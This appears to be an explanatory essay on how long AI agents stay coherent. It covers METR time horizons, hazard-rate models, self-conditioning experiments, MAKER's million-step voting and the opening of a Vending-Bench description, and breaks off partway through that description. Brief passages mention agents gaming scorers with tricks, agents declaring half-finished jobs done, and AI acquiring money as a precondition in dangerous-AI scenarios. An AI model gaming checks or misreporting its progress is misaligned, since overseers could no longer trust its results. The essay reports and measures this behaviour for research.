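# How long AI agents can keep working coherently, and whether this differs from doing hard tasks

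## Running time and task difficulty as separate measures

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop. It reads a description of its situation, acts through a software tool, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes the job or something stops it. In late 2026, the strongest agents complete software tasks that would take a human expert about a working week. Yet they may lose track of what they are doing in a long job with no hard parts, such as keeping a small shop stocked and answering its customers for a month, even though they would usually get each decision right on its own.

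In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use the title phrase to mean that a model may handle single steps very well while an agent built on it still can't be trusted to complete a job with many steps. Typically, the agent forgets an earlier decision, declares a half-finished job done, or drifts from its original goal. They call this gap the primary bottleneck for putting agents to lasting use. They may be right, but they found their papers by searching for work on long tasks, so the survey was likely to make long tasks look like the central problem.

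An agent may fail at a long job because one part was too hard for it, or because it had been running too long, even though it could handle every part. These two causes probably need different remedies. Much of the confusion between them arises because people measure the length of an agent's work in several largely unrelated ways.

### The agent loop and the context window

A language model on its own only continues text. A developer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in a program called a harness (some papers say "scaffold"). The harness gives the model a text describing the task and the available tools. The model answers with a tool call, such as a command to open a file. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Each such round is a step, and a long run can take thousands of steps.

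In most current agents, the model does not change during a run. At each step it works only from the text it is given. The context window is the maximum size of this text, measured in tokens (short words or pieces of words). Each step adds more text, such as the contents of a file, an error message, or the model's own reasoning, so a long run eventually fills the window.

The harness can then drop the oldest text. More often it uses compaction, in which a model summarizes the earlier part of the run and the summary replaces the original text. A more drastic option is the context reset, which restarts the model with an empty window and only the notes or files that earlier steps left behind. Such written memory (to-do lists, progress notes, a database the agent can query) is also useful with compaction, and harnesses for long coding sessions rely heavily on it.

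All of these methods lose information. Suppose a coding agent repairs a fault in a payment system, and the repair works only with the old version of the database. If the summary records that the fault is fixed but omits this condition, the agent will relearn it only if it rereads the code and notices it. The repair may break hundreds of steps later, when the agent upgrades the database, even if every step after the summary was reasonable given what the agent could see.

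Chen and colleagues distinguish three things that are often conflated: the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and whether information from one session is available in a later one. The first depends on the task, the second on the model, and the third on the whole system. Each can vary without the others. An agent with a small context window can get through thousands of steps if its harness condenses earlier work enough. Even a model with a very large window starts each session with no information from the last one if nothing saves its notes. The survey also reports a recurring finding that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, so any figure for how long a model can keep working applies to the model and harness together.

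### Four clocks

An agent that runs for a week and an agent that does a week's work can differ by a factor of a hundred in how much work they do. It helps to distinguish four measures of time.

Elapsed time is real time from the start of a run, including any time the agent spends waiting. It is the measure that matters to people who rely on the agent, because more can change in the world during a longer run. Agents seem to be bad at judging it. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can predict and control how long they work, notes that agents keep failing even when they can read timestamps, so the lack of a clock is not the only problem.

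Simulated time is the time that passes inside a simulation. A simulated year of running a business may take only hours of elapsed time, because the simulation can skip waits such as those for deliveries. Such a run can test whether an agent keeps its accounts and plans in order over many simulated days, but it exposes the agent only to the surprises that the designers put in, not to a real year's worth.

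Steps and tokens measure how much text the model processes, which is often the most informative measure of running time for questions about coherence. A model processes nothing between steps, so an overnight wait affects it no differently from a one-second wait unless new text has arrived. A run can use many tokens without requiring hard decisions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that runs in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, exceed 20 million tokens although the decisions are simple. The paper contrasts Vending-Bench with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems in which runs are limited to at most eight hours of elapsed time.

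Human working time is how long a person with the right skills would need to do the same work. It describes the work, not how long the agent takes to do it.

A step count can also mislead. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes the steps a task requires from the steps an agent takes, because repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty. A run may therefore be long because the agent kept failing, when a better agent would have stopped much sooner. None of the four clocks measures consequences. The paper's running example is an agent run of 98 actions over 22 minutes, in which only two actions changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

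*ReLiveGym* (2026), a test environment that replays weeks of real data in chronological order, distinguishes long-running agents, which work non-stop on a programming or research problem, from long-lived agents, which act occasionally over days or months in a world that changes whether or not they act. A long-lived agent that watches the news for events that move a market, for example, has to act at the right moment and notice when its information is out of date. An agent that spends a day writing a program on an isolated computer rarely has to do either, because the files stay as it left them.

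### How a long run goes wrong

Researchers most often use the word "coherence" for what an agent has to preserve. An agent is coherent when its actions stay consistent with one goal, one plan and the facts so far, across the whole run. Chen and colleagues define it in much the same way and allow the plan to evolve. An agent that changes course because it has learned something is therefore still coherent, unlike one that does so because it has forgotten why it chose the old plan.

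An agent can lose coherence through drift or derailment. Drift is a gradual movement away from the original goal, instructions or way of working. For example, a coding agent asked to make a program faster might spend more and more of its steps tidying the layout of the code. The tidying may even be useful, and an observer who looks at any ten steps may see nothing wrong. Derailment is a sudden break after which the agent stops doing useful work on its task and rarely recovers, as when it repeats the same failing command for the rest of the run.

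Context exhaustion occurs when the text of a run no longer fits in the window. Evidence suggests that this does not fully explain why agents go astray. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, describes studies of web-browsing agents that succeeded at 40–50% of tasks in short form but at fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history of interaction, even though the information they needed was still in the window. According to an analysis of the records, most failures came from agents losing track of the objective and getting stuck in repetitive loops, and comparatively few from an inability to find the facts. In a related study of software agents over long conversations, performance fell faster and faster as the conversation grew. Agents re-read files they had already processed and repeated tool calls that had already failed, and some wrote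 redundant summaries that took up more of the window.

Those studies date from late 2025, and newer models would surely score higher, but the distinction they support between running out of context and losing coherence should outlast the percentages. An agent can go off track with plenty of room left in its context window, and one that has run out of room can still continue well from a good summary. A larger window solves the problem of running out of room, but it won't necessarily fix other failures.

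### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how much agents can do is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's difficulty by its length, meaning how long a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

To measure how long tasks take humans, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They attempt each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times (for two times, the square root of their product), which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. *On the estimation and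 validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis covering 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, reports that a typical task had about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human measurements and used an expert's value instead.

Next the agents attempt the same tasks, six independent runs for each, up to a limit on tokens and time. A program scores each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers check suspicious successes for tricks that satisfy the scorer without doing the work. METR then fits a logistic curve for each agent. If $p$ is the probability of success on a task that takes a human the time $t$, the curve has the form

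$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where $\alpha$ reflects how capable the agent is and $\beta$ how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. At $p = 0.5$ the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is $t = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$. Take invented values of 4.9 for $\alpha$ and 0.7 for $\beta$, with time in minutes. The horizon is then $2^7$, or 128 minutes. Each doubling of task length lowers the left side by 0.7, so the same agent has a predicted success rate of 67% on one-hour tasks (64 minutes, to be exact) and 33% on tasks of a little over four hours. Its 80% horizon is only about 32 minutes.

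The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's success rate can differ greatly from one task to the next. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between an hour and a half and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

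Human time also tracks difficulty unevenly. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relation between the two with a flexible curve, and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took humans longer were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the relation was close to linear, which is decent support for using human time as a stand-in for difficulty on this kind of task.

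### The values in November 2026

Horizons have grown fast. *Beyond the Leaderboard* recounts that in the spring of 2025, leading models nearly always succeeded on tasks that took skilled people under about four minutes, but succeeded less than a tenth of the time on tasks that took more than about four hours. METR estimated at the time that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a member of METR's staff, reported horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later.

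By then METR's suite had too few long tasks to measure the strongest agents well. It had about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none longer than 30 hours, according to a note on modelling assumptions from METR (2026). When an agent solves most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time is close to or beyond the longest in the suite. The 95% confidence interval for that length ran from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite at the time.

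METR published a new version of its task suite on November 20, 2026, described by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that should take humans far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the older rate of doubling every seven months.

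"About a work week" is a rough estimate. METR's intervals have historically reached a factor of two in each direction, and further for the strongest models. The new suite's longer tasks should reduce the ceiling effect that made the estimate for Opus 4.6 unreliable. But few people can spend weeks on a timed test task, and if the human times for the longest tasks are mostly estimates, long horizons will be measured less precisely. The rate of growth is considerably more certain than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to include uncertainty about the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. However, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one human and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could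 be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

In the same update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Both tasks call for judgment and are hard to score automatically, whereas the week-long horizon applies to work with a checkable answer.

### Horizon and running time

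METR's time horizon measures task difficulty, and METR says outright that it is not the length of time an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, partly because they need to look up less and often write in one go what a person would write in several attempts. A note on METR's site by one of the original paper's main authors describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI system can replace with a 50% chance of success. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the statistical calculation does not include the time an AI system takes.

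The way METR runs its tests confirms this. METR said that on the suite it used until November, the thousand or so runs in one evaluation should in theory finish in about a day, which would be impossible if single runs lasted much longer than that. An agent could get a time horizon of many hours on that suite without ever running overnight.

METR also restricts what counts as a long task. By its definition, solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a thousand people could each solve one without communicating. METR's idea of a long task is closer to repairing a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that someone can understand only if they remember what they have already tried. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* similarly calls a task long-horizon when the outcome depends on keeping track of a situation, respecting dependencies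 or recovering from errors across repeated interactions.

Running time and difficulty are harder to separate than METR's answer suggests, because the time a human expert needs for a task reflects both. A task that takes an expert a week usually has harder parts than a ten-minute task, but it also has more parts, and more of them depend on earlier ones. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, even gave this greater number of steps as the reason it worked, since agents seemed to struggle with stringing many actions together more than they lacked the skill for single steps. A rising horizon is therefore some evidence that agents are getting better at staying coherent over many steps. How far that improvement carries over to weeks of operation is disputed.

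The 50% time horizon should be generalized cautiously. The tasks in the earlier suite were self-contained and well specified, and METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer with no background knowledge of the project could do in two hours. None of the tasks involved interacting with a human, whereas most human projects that last months involve other people. Horizons also vary between fields by orders of magnitude. In a follow-up, METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times lower, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. A 50% success rate is also low for an agent working unsupervised. According to the METR note, measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

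Two agents can run for the same length of time and do very different amounts of human work, measured in the hours a person would need. The amount of human work in a run is the elapsed time multiplied by the share of it that the agent spends working and by the agent's speed relative to a person. A coding agent that works for 24 hours without a pause at five times human speed does 120 hours of human work, or three working weeks, if every minute is productive. If it spends much of that time undoing its own mistakes, it does much less in the same 24 hours. An agent that minds a shop and has about two minutes' worth of human work each hour, such as answering a question or changing a price, does 48 minutes of human work over 24 hours. At five times human speed, this takes it less than ten minutes.

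Human working time can also overstate how long an agent has stayed coherent. An agent working at five times human speed finishes a person's 40-hour week of work in eight hours, so a one-week horizon may show only that it can stay coherent for a working day. The shop agent, meanwhile, takes 30 days to get through 24 hours of human work. A 40-hour horizon doesn't show that an agent can manage this, because the month is not a single 24-hour task. If the hourly check-ins are independent, the month is 720 two-minute tasks, and a mistake that is rare in any one of them has 720 chances to happen. If they are connected, because a discount promised on the 3rd falls due on the 28th, the agent has to remember one small fact through 25 days and hundreds of unrelated messages, very likely across several compactions or resets. A person would need only a few seconds to honour the discount, so human working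 time gives almost no weight to the part of the job most likely to go wrong.

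## Long chains of easy steps: the controlled experiments

Even a very small error rate ruins a long enough job if nothing corrects the errors. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, its steps are independent, and a single mistake spoils the result. Its chance of completing $n$ steps is then $p^n$. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that at 99% accuracy, this chance drops below one half at step 69. By step 100 it is about 37%. At 99.9% accuracy, it falls to about 37% by step 1,000.

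The same formula gives the number of steps an agent can complete with a chosen probability $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For $s = 0.5$ and $p$ close to 1, the length is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws the optimistic conclusion that a model improving from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step can complete chains ten times as long, even though it seems to have barely improved on a test of single steps.

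The formula assumes that an agent's accuracy stays constant, that its errors are independent and that it never corrects them. The experiments suggest that each assumption fails in some settings. If all three always held, staying coherent would not be a separate problem, because agents would fail at long jobs only when their single steps were not quite reliable enough, and step 900 would be no riskier than step 9.

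### Ord's half-life

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with deaths and breakdowns, has a continuous version of the same model. The hazard rate is the chance of fatal failure in the next moment, given survival so far. If it has a constant value $\lambda$, the chance of surviving to time $t$ is

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

This is the law of radioactive decay, with a half-life of $\ln 2/\lambda$. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents' success on METR's tasks follows this curve, which would make an agent's 50% time horizon its half-life. As in METR's measure, $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, not the time the agent runs.

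The model predicts how far the horizon shrinks when the required success rate rises. Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of $-\ln 0.8/\lambda$, and setting it to 0.5 gives a 50% horizon of $-\ln 0.5/\lambda$. The unknown $\lambda$ cancels when one divides the first by the second:

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

An agent with a one-hour half-life would therefore have an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes, or 0.32 of its 50% horizon, and a 99% horizon of less than one minute. METR originally estimated the 50% and 80% horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in its first study, at 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites estimates of about 55 and 20 minutes that METR reported for the same model in March 2026, a ratio of 0.36. The predicted ratio lies between these two, but the estimates are too noisy to confirm it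 precisely.

Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. On this account, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Humans in METR's data did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Humans may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, although Ord notes that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

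### Rising, flat and falling hazards

The shape of the hazard matters to anyone running an agent for longer than they have tested it. A flat hazard means an agent ten hours into a run is as likely to fail in the next hour as one that has just started. A rising hazard means something accumulates, such as errors, clutter in the context window or obligations to keep track of. Short tests then overestimate how reliable the agent will be on long runs, and restarting it may help. A falling hazard means most failures come early, perhaps because the agent misunderstood the job, so a run that has survived its first hours deserves more trust.

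The Weibull curve, a standard generalization of exponential decay, covers all three cases with one extra parameter $k$:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/c)^k}$$

Here $c$ sets the time scale. The hazard is flat if $k = 1$, rises over time if $k > 1$ and falls if $k < 1$. If an agent survives its first hour in 90% of runs and the hazard is flat, it survives ten hours in 35% of runs. With the same first-hour survival, the ten-hour figure is 66% for $k = 0.6$ and 4% for $k = 1.5$.

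Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) withdrew his earlier hypothesis. A reanalysis of METR's data with the Weibull curve had put $k$ significantly below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and at about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout a task, but nearly the same $k$. Ord also warned that METR's own curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. So nobody knows how long a task can be before agents stop being highly reliable at it.

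The evidence for a falling hazard has since weakened. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of this kind can't show how the hazard changes within a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. If an agent had a 10% chance of failing in each minute of half the tasks and a 1% chance in the rest, it would succeed on about 63% of ten-minute tasks and 27% of one-hour tasks. Someone who saw only these averages would calculate a hazard of 4.6% per minute for the first 10 minutes and 1.6% for the next 50, even though the hazard was constant within each task.

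Zhao addresses this by using repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a 30-minute task as in one run of a comparable 60-minute task, because both require 60 minutes without a failure. If agents succeed in the two short runs more often than in the single long one, the hazard is rising. In METR's public records of individual runs, Zhao found no model for which this comparison clearly indicated a falling hazard. It indicated a rising hazard for the five strongest models in the older of two datasets, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the newer dataset, it indicated a rising hazard for nine of the ten strongest models in the main analysis, but for none of them when Zhao kept only tasks that humans had been timed on.

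These results depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, such as that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of difficulty is the same at every task length. Even if the results are correct, the explanation could be that tasks which take humans twice as long are more than twice as hard for agents, rather than that agents get worse as they go. METR's data never include the same task at two lengths, so separating these explanations requires an experiment that lengthens a task without making its steps harder.

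### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues built such a task. They give the model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn they name one or more words, and the model must look up their numbers, add them to a running total and report the result. The model needs no plan, because each turn names the words to look up, and no outside knowledge, because the dictionary is in its context window. The researchers can lengthen the task by adding turns or naming more words per turn.

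The first experiment tested seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on one word per turn, without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted considerably more turns than smaller ones that did equally well on the first turn.

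When the researchers tested looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers separately, models stayed close to perfect over long runs. Accuracy declined slowly when models had to keep a running total of numbers supplied directly, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The decline apparently came from having to maintain a changing value while doing something else.

### Self-conditioning

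Accuracy on single turns also fell as the runs went on, whereas the $p^n$ formula assumes it stays constant. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so one early mistake did not make every later turn count as wrong.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers, keeping the format but controlling how many answers were wrong. When every earlier answer was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to length. When they put more errors into a record of the same length, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. They use the term self-conditioning for this tendency of a model to make more mistakes after seeing its own earlier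 ones. A plausible cause is that language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and in a record full of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation.

Larger models solved only the first problem. With a clean record, models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100, but errors in the record still lowered their accuracy. Reasoning made a bigger difference than size, as Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and the harness removed old reasoning from the record, so each turn was close to a fresh start. Training may also have helped, since reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at the task rather than for continuing the text plausibly. Asking models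 without this training to think step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

Reasoning also let models handle more words in one turn. Without it, even the largest models tested couldn't reliably add more than six. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. But these sums were done within a single answer, so they are weak evidence of what would happen over 2,176 separate turns.

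The researchers also tried simpler remedies. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a lot, but only because the latest total contains everything the next turn needs. Asking models to recheck their totals had mixed results. Some Gemma models improved at first but then filled their context windows sooner, while Qwen3 reasoning models made new arithmetic errors during the check.

Errors also follow errors in more realistic work, but the cause is harder to establish. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that one wrong step makes the next 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. In an older coding agent built on GPT-4, according to figures in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 90.5% of edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. Some of this is surely because errors cluster in hard tasks, so a wrong step is partly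 a sign of a hard problem. Sinha and colleagues reviewed published records of failed agent runs and judged that between 20% and 48% of failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They note that it is often debatable which steps were wrong.

The effect has not disappeared in newer models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that wrong answers in their earlier turns could lead models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make mistakes on problems they had been confident about. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which tested ten models, including Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, reports that success fell faster than $p^n$ predicts as tasks got longer. For example, a Qwen3 model succeeded on 22% of long tasks when the formula predicted 33%. But average success across the ten models fell from 76% on short tasks to only about 51% on tasks roughly four times as long, while the formula would have predicted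 about 34% for a model with the average score on short tasks.

### Which parts of a task wear out

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured the hazard separately for different parts of one easy job. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed a ledger of 400 records, one per step. For each record it had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

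In 8,000 steps over 20 runs, the model never got the count wrong. Errors in copying and adding stayed at around four or five per thousand steps, although a modest rise is possible. Errors in spotting duplicates rose about sixfold after step 200, from 1.9 to 11 per thousand. But the model got no worse at spotting codes that had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier. The extra errors came from codes that had appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, which by design could occur only late in a run, and from new codes that the model mistook for duplicates. So the error rate rose at least partly because lengthening the task also made it harder, with more codes to remember over greater distances.

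Extra text hurt performance more than extra steps. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. Adding a list of the codes seen so far, which should have helped, also made the count wrong in every run. Repeating the rules before each record led to duplicate errors within 25 steps in all eight runs with this change.

Serval then changed one of the model's own counts to a number 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a short reminder of the true count came before every message, the model returned to the true count within two steps, again in all 20 runs. These results are for one small model, but they suggest that a harness should restate the few facts that matter instead of adding more background.

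Shortening the history can also hurt performance. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models on chains of up to 32 operations, such as updating account balances. Shortening the history without changing the number of operations made success fall faster as the chains grew. Mittal attributes this to the loss of earlier work that the models still relied on. Sinha's models, by contrast, improved with a shorter history because they needed only the latest total.

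Mittal also had agents follow a hidden chain of links, where they had to inspect each link to find the next. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with sixteen. The $p^n$ formula fit the success rates better than the alternatives tried in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard, but the average seems to include runs that had already gone wrong. If an early mistake makes later answers wrong too, accuracy falls even when the chance of a first mistake stays the same.

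### Old history before a short task

A long history may hurt an agent's performance even when the agent itself has taken only a few steps. *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on live websites, in the web experiments that *Beyond the Leaderboard* describes. The researchers split each of 56 tasks that an agent could already do into two parts, such as finding hotels near an airport and then finding restaurants near "that airport". Between the parts they inserted records of unrelated tasks until the history reached a chosen length between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens.

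Success rates fell much further for some models than for others. With no inserted history, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded 44% of the time and its reasoning model o4-mini 46%. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 fell to 3% and o4-mini to 21%. Of all attempts, 44% of GPT-4.1's and 43% of o4-mini's ended in loops, compared with 17% of Claude 3.7's. Agents stuck in a loop mostly stayed there, even when explicitly instructed to recognize loops and try something else. Having the model first summarize what mattered for the current task modestly helped three of the four models.

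Failure to use information from earlier in the history mattered more than the summary in *Beyond the Leaderboard* suggests. Depending on the model, the agent failed to return to the right website in 40% to 72% of attempts, and in most of these cases it continued the last unrelated task instead. The comparison also involved more than length, because the researchers left the agent on the website of the last inserted task, so it had to notice that it was in the wrong place.

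### Recovery

The $p^n$ formula gives the chance of making no mistakes at all, but most jobs don't require that. A programmer who breaks a program, sees a test fail and repairs it has still done the job. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* shows the effect of repair with a small mathematical model. At each step, an agent with no uncorrected error has a 3% chance of making one, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of ending the run. Without repairs, the agent survives 100 steps about 10% of the time. With a 25% chance of repairing an outstanding error at each step, it survives about 60% of the time, even though it is just as likely to make errors. In the long run, its hazard settles at about 0.5% per step.

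An agent can therefore run for a long time on fairly unreliable steps if it catches its mistakes. Research surveyed by Chen and colleagues finds that asking a model to reconsider its own answer, with no new information, does not reliably improve its reasoning, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that it can turn correct answers into wrong ones. Feedback from outside works better. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports that coding agents tend to overlook their own mistakes but recover anyway, because error messages and failed tests expose them. Agents that operate a computer through its screen often notice that something is wrong but get too little feedback to recover.

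This complicates the obvious fix for self-conditioning, deleting mistakes from the record. Sinha's running sum exists only in the text, so correcting the text corrects everything. But if an agent deletes the wrong file, the file is still missing after the harness removes the mistake from its history, and the agent no longer has a record of why. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) varied the record of an error and its consequences separately, with the result stated in its title. It also describes an earlier experiment in which agents repeated a failed action most often when they retried with the failed step removed from their history.

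### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme form of error correction on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests, reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

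Their system, MAKER, uses a separate model call for each move, so no call includes a long history. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The system then passes that move and position to a fresh call and discards the earlier history. The error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew, presumably because every call was equally short.

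A flat hazard alone would not have been enough, since at 99.9% accuracy the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. MAKER therefore samples several answers for each move and accepts one only when it is $k$ votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, where all wrong answers agree with each other, the chance of completing $n$ moves is

$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-n}$$

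With $p = 0.99$ and a lead of three votes, this gives about a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves. A lead of four raises it to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so very long tasks need only a few more votes per move than short ones.

Voting works only if the samples don't all make the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues found that unusually long or badly formatted answers were more likely to be wrong, and that discarding them made two votes on the same move less likely to both be wrong. When the winning answer had to lead by three votes, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning, completed the whole puzzle without an error, though one move took 18 rounds of voting. But majority voting hardly helped in Sinha's experiment, perhaps because every vote came from a model reading the same history with the same mistakes in it.

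The million moves show that a model can stay accurate over a long run if the system around it carries the state and checks each step. But the puzzle is unusually well suited to this method, because the researchers supplied the strategy, every move had one correct answer that a program could compare between votes, and a few lines of text held everything relevant about the past. Meyerson and colleagues leave open which important problems can be divided up in this way. They got promising early results when they had models do the dividing themselves, but the task was multiplying large numbers, where a correct answer is still easy to recognize.

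## Vending-Bench: breakdowns in a simple simulated business

Even a tiny business leaves more room for misunderstanding than a puzzle like the Towers of Hanoi, because deliveries come late, customers stay away in bad weather, and nobody tells the owner whether yesterday's decision was right. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025) tested how long language models could keep a simulated vending machine going. Backlund and Petersson run Andon Labs, which tests AI agents. The models they used are long out of date, and newer ones regularly get through a full simulated year, but the published records are still worth studying because they show how agents broke down at a job in which every task was easy.

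Backlund and Petersson were puzzled that models with expert knowledge in many fields did so little of the world's remote work. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had speculated that what they lacked was long-term coherence. METR had found that agents gained much less than humans from extra time, but its tasks were difficult machine-learning research problems, so the agents may have lacked ability as well as coherence. If every part of a job is easy, a failure is more likely to come from the length of the run.

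In *Autonomous Organizations*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Vending-Bench's creators said that any adult could run the business and that even a simple fixed program could do it passably. They chose a vending machine over an online shop because people walk past a machine and buy from it even if its owner is bad at the job, while a new online shop may never get a customer. They also wanted to track AI's ability to acquire money over a long period, because many scenarios in which AI becomes dangerous require that ability.

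### The simulated business

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It has to find wholesalers with a search engine, order products by email, wait for deliveries, keep the machine stocked, set prices and collect the cash. It gives written instructions for the physical work to a sub-agent, a second model that stands in for a human helper or a robot. The sub-agent can move products from storage into the machine, and the main agent can query it afterwards about what it did.

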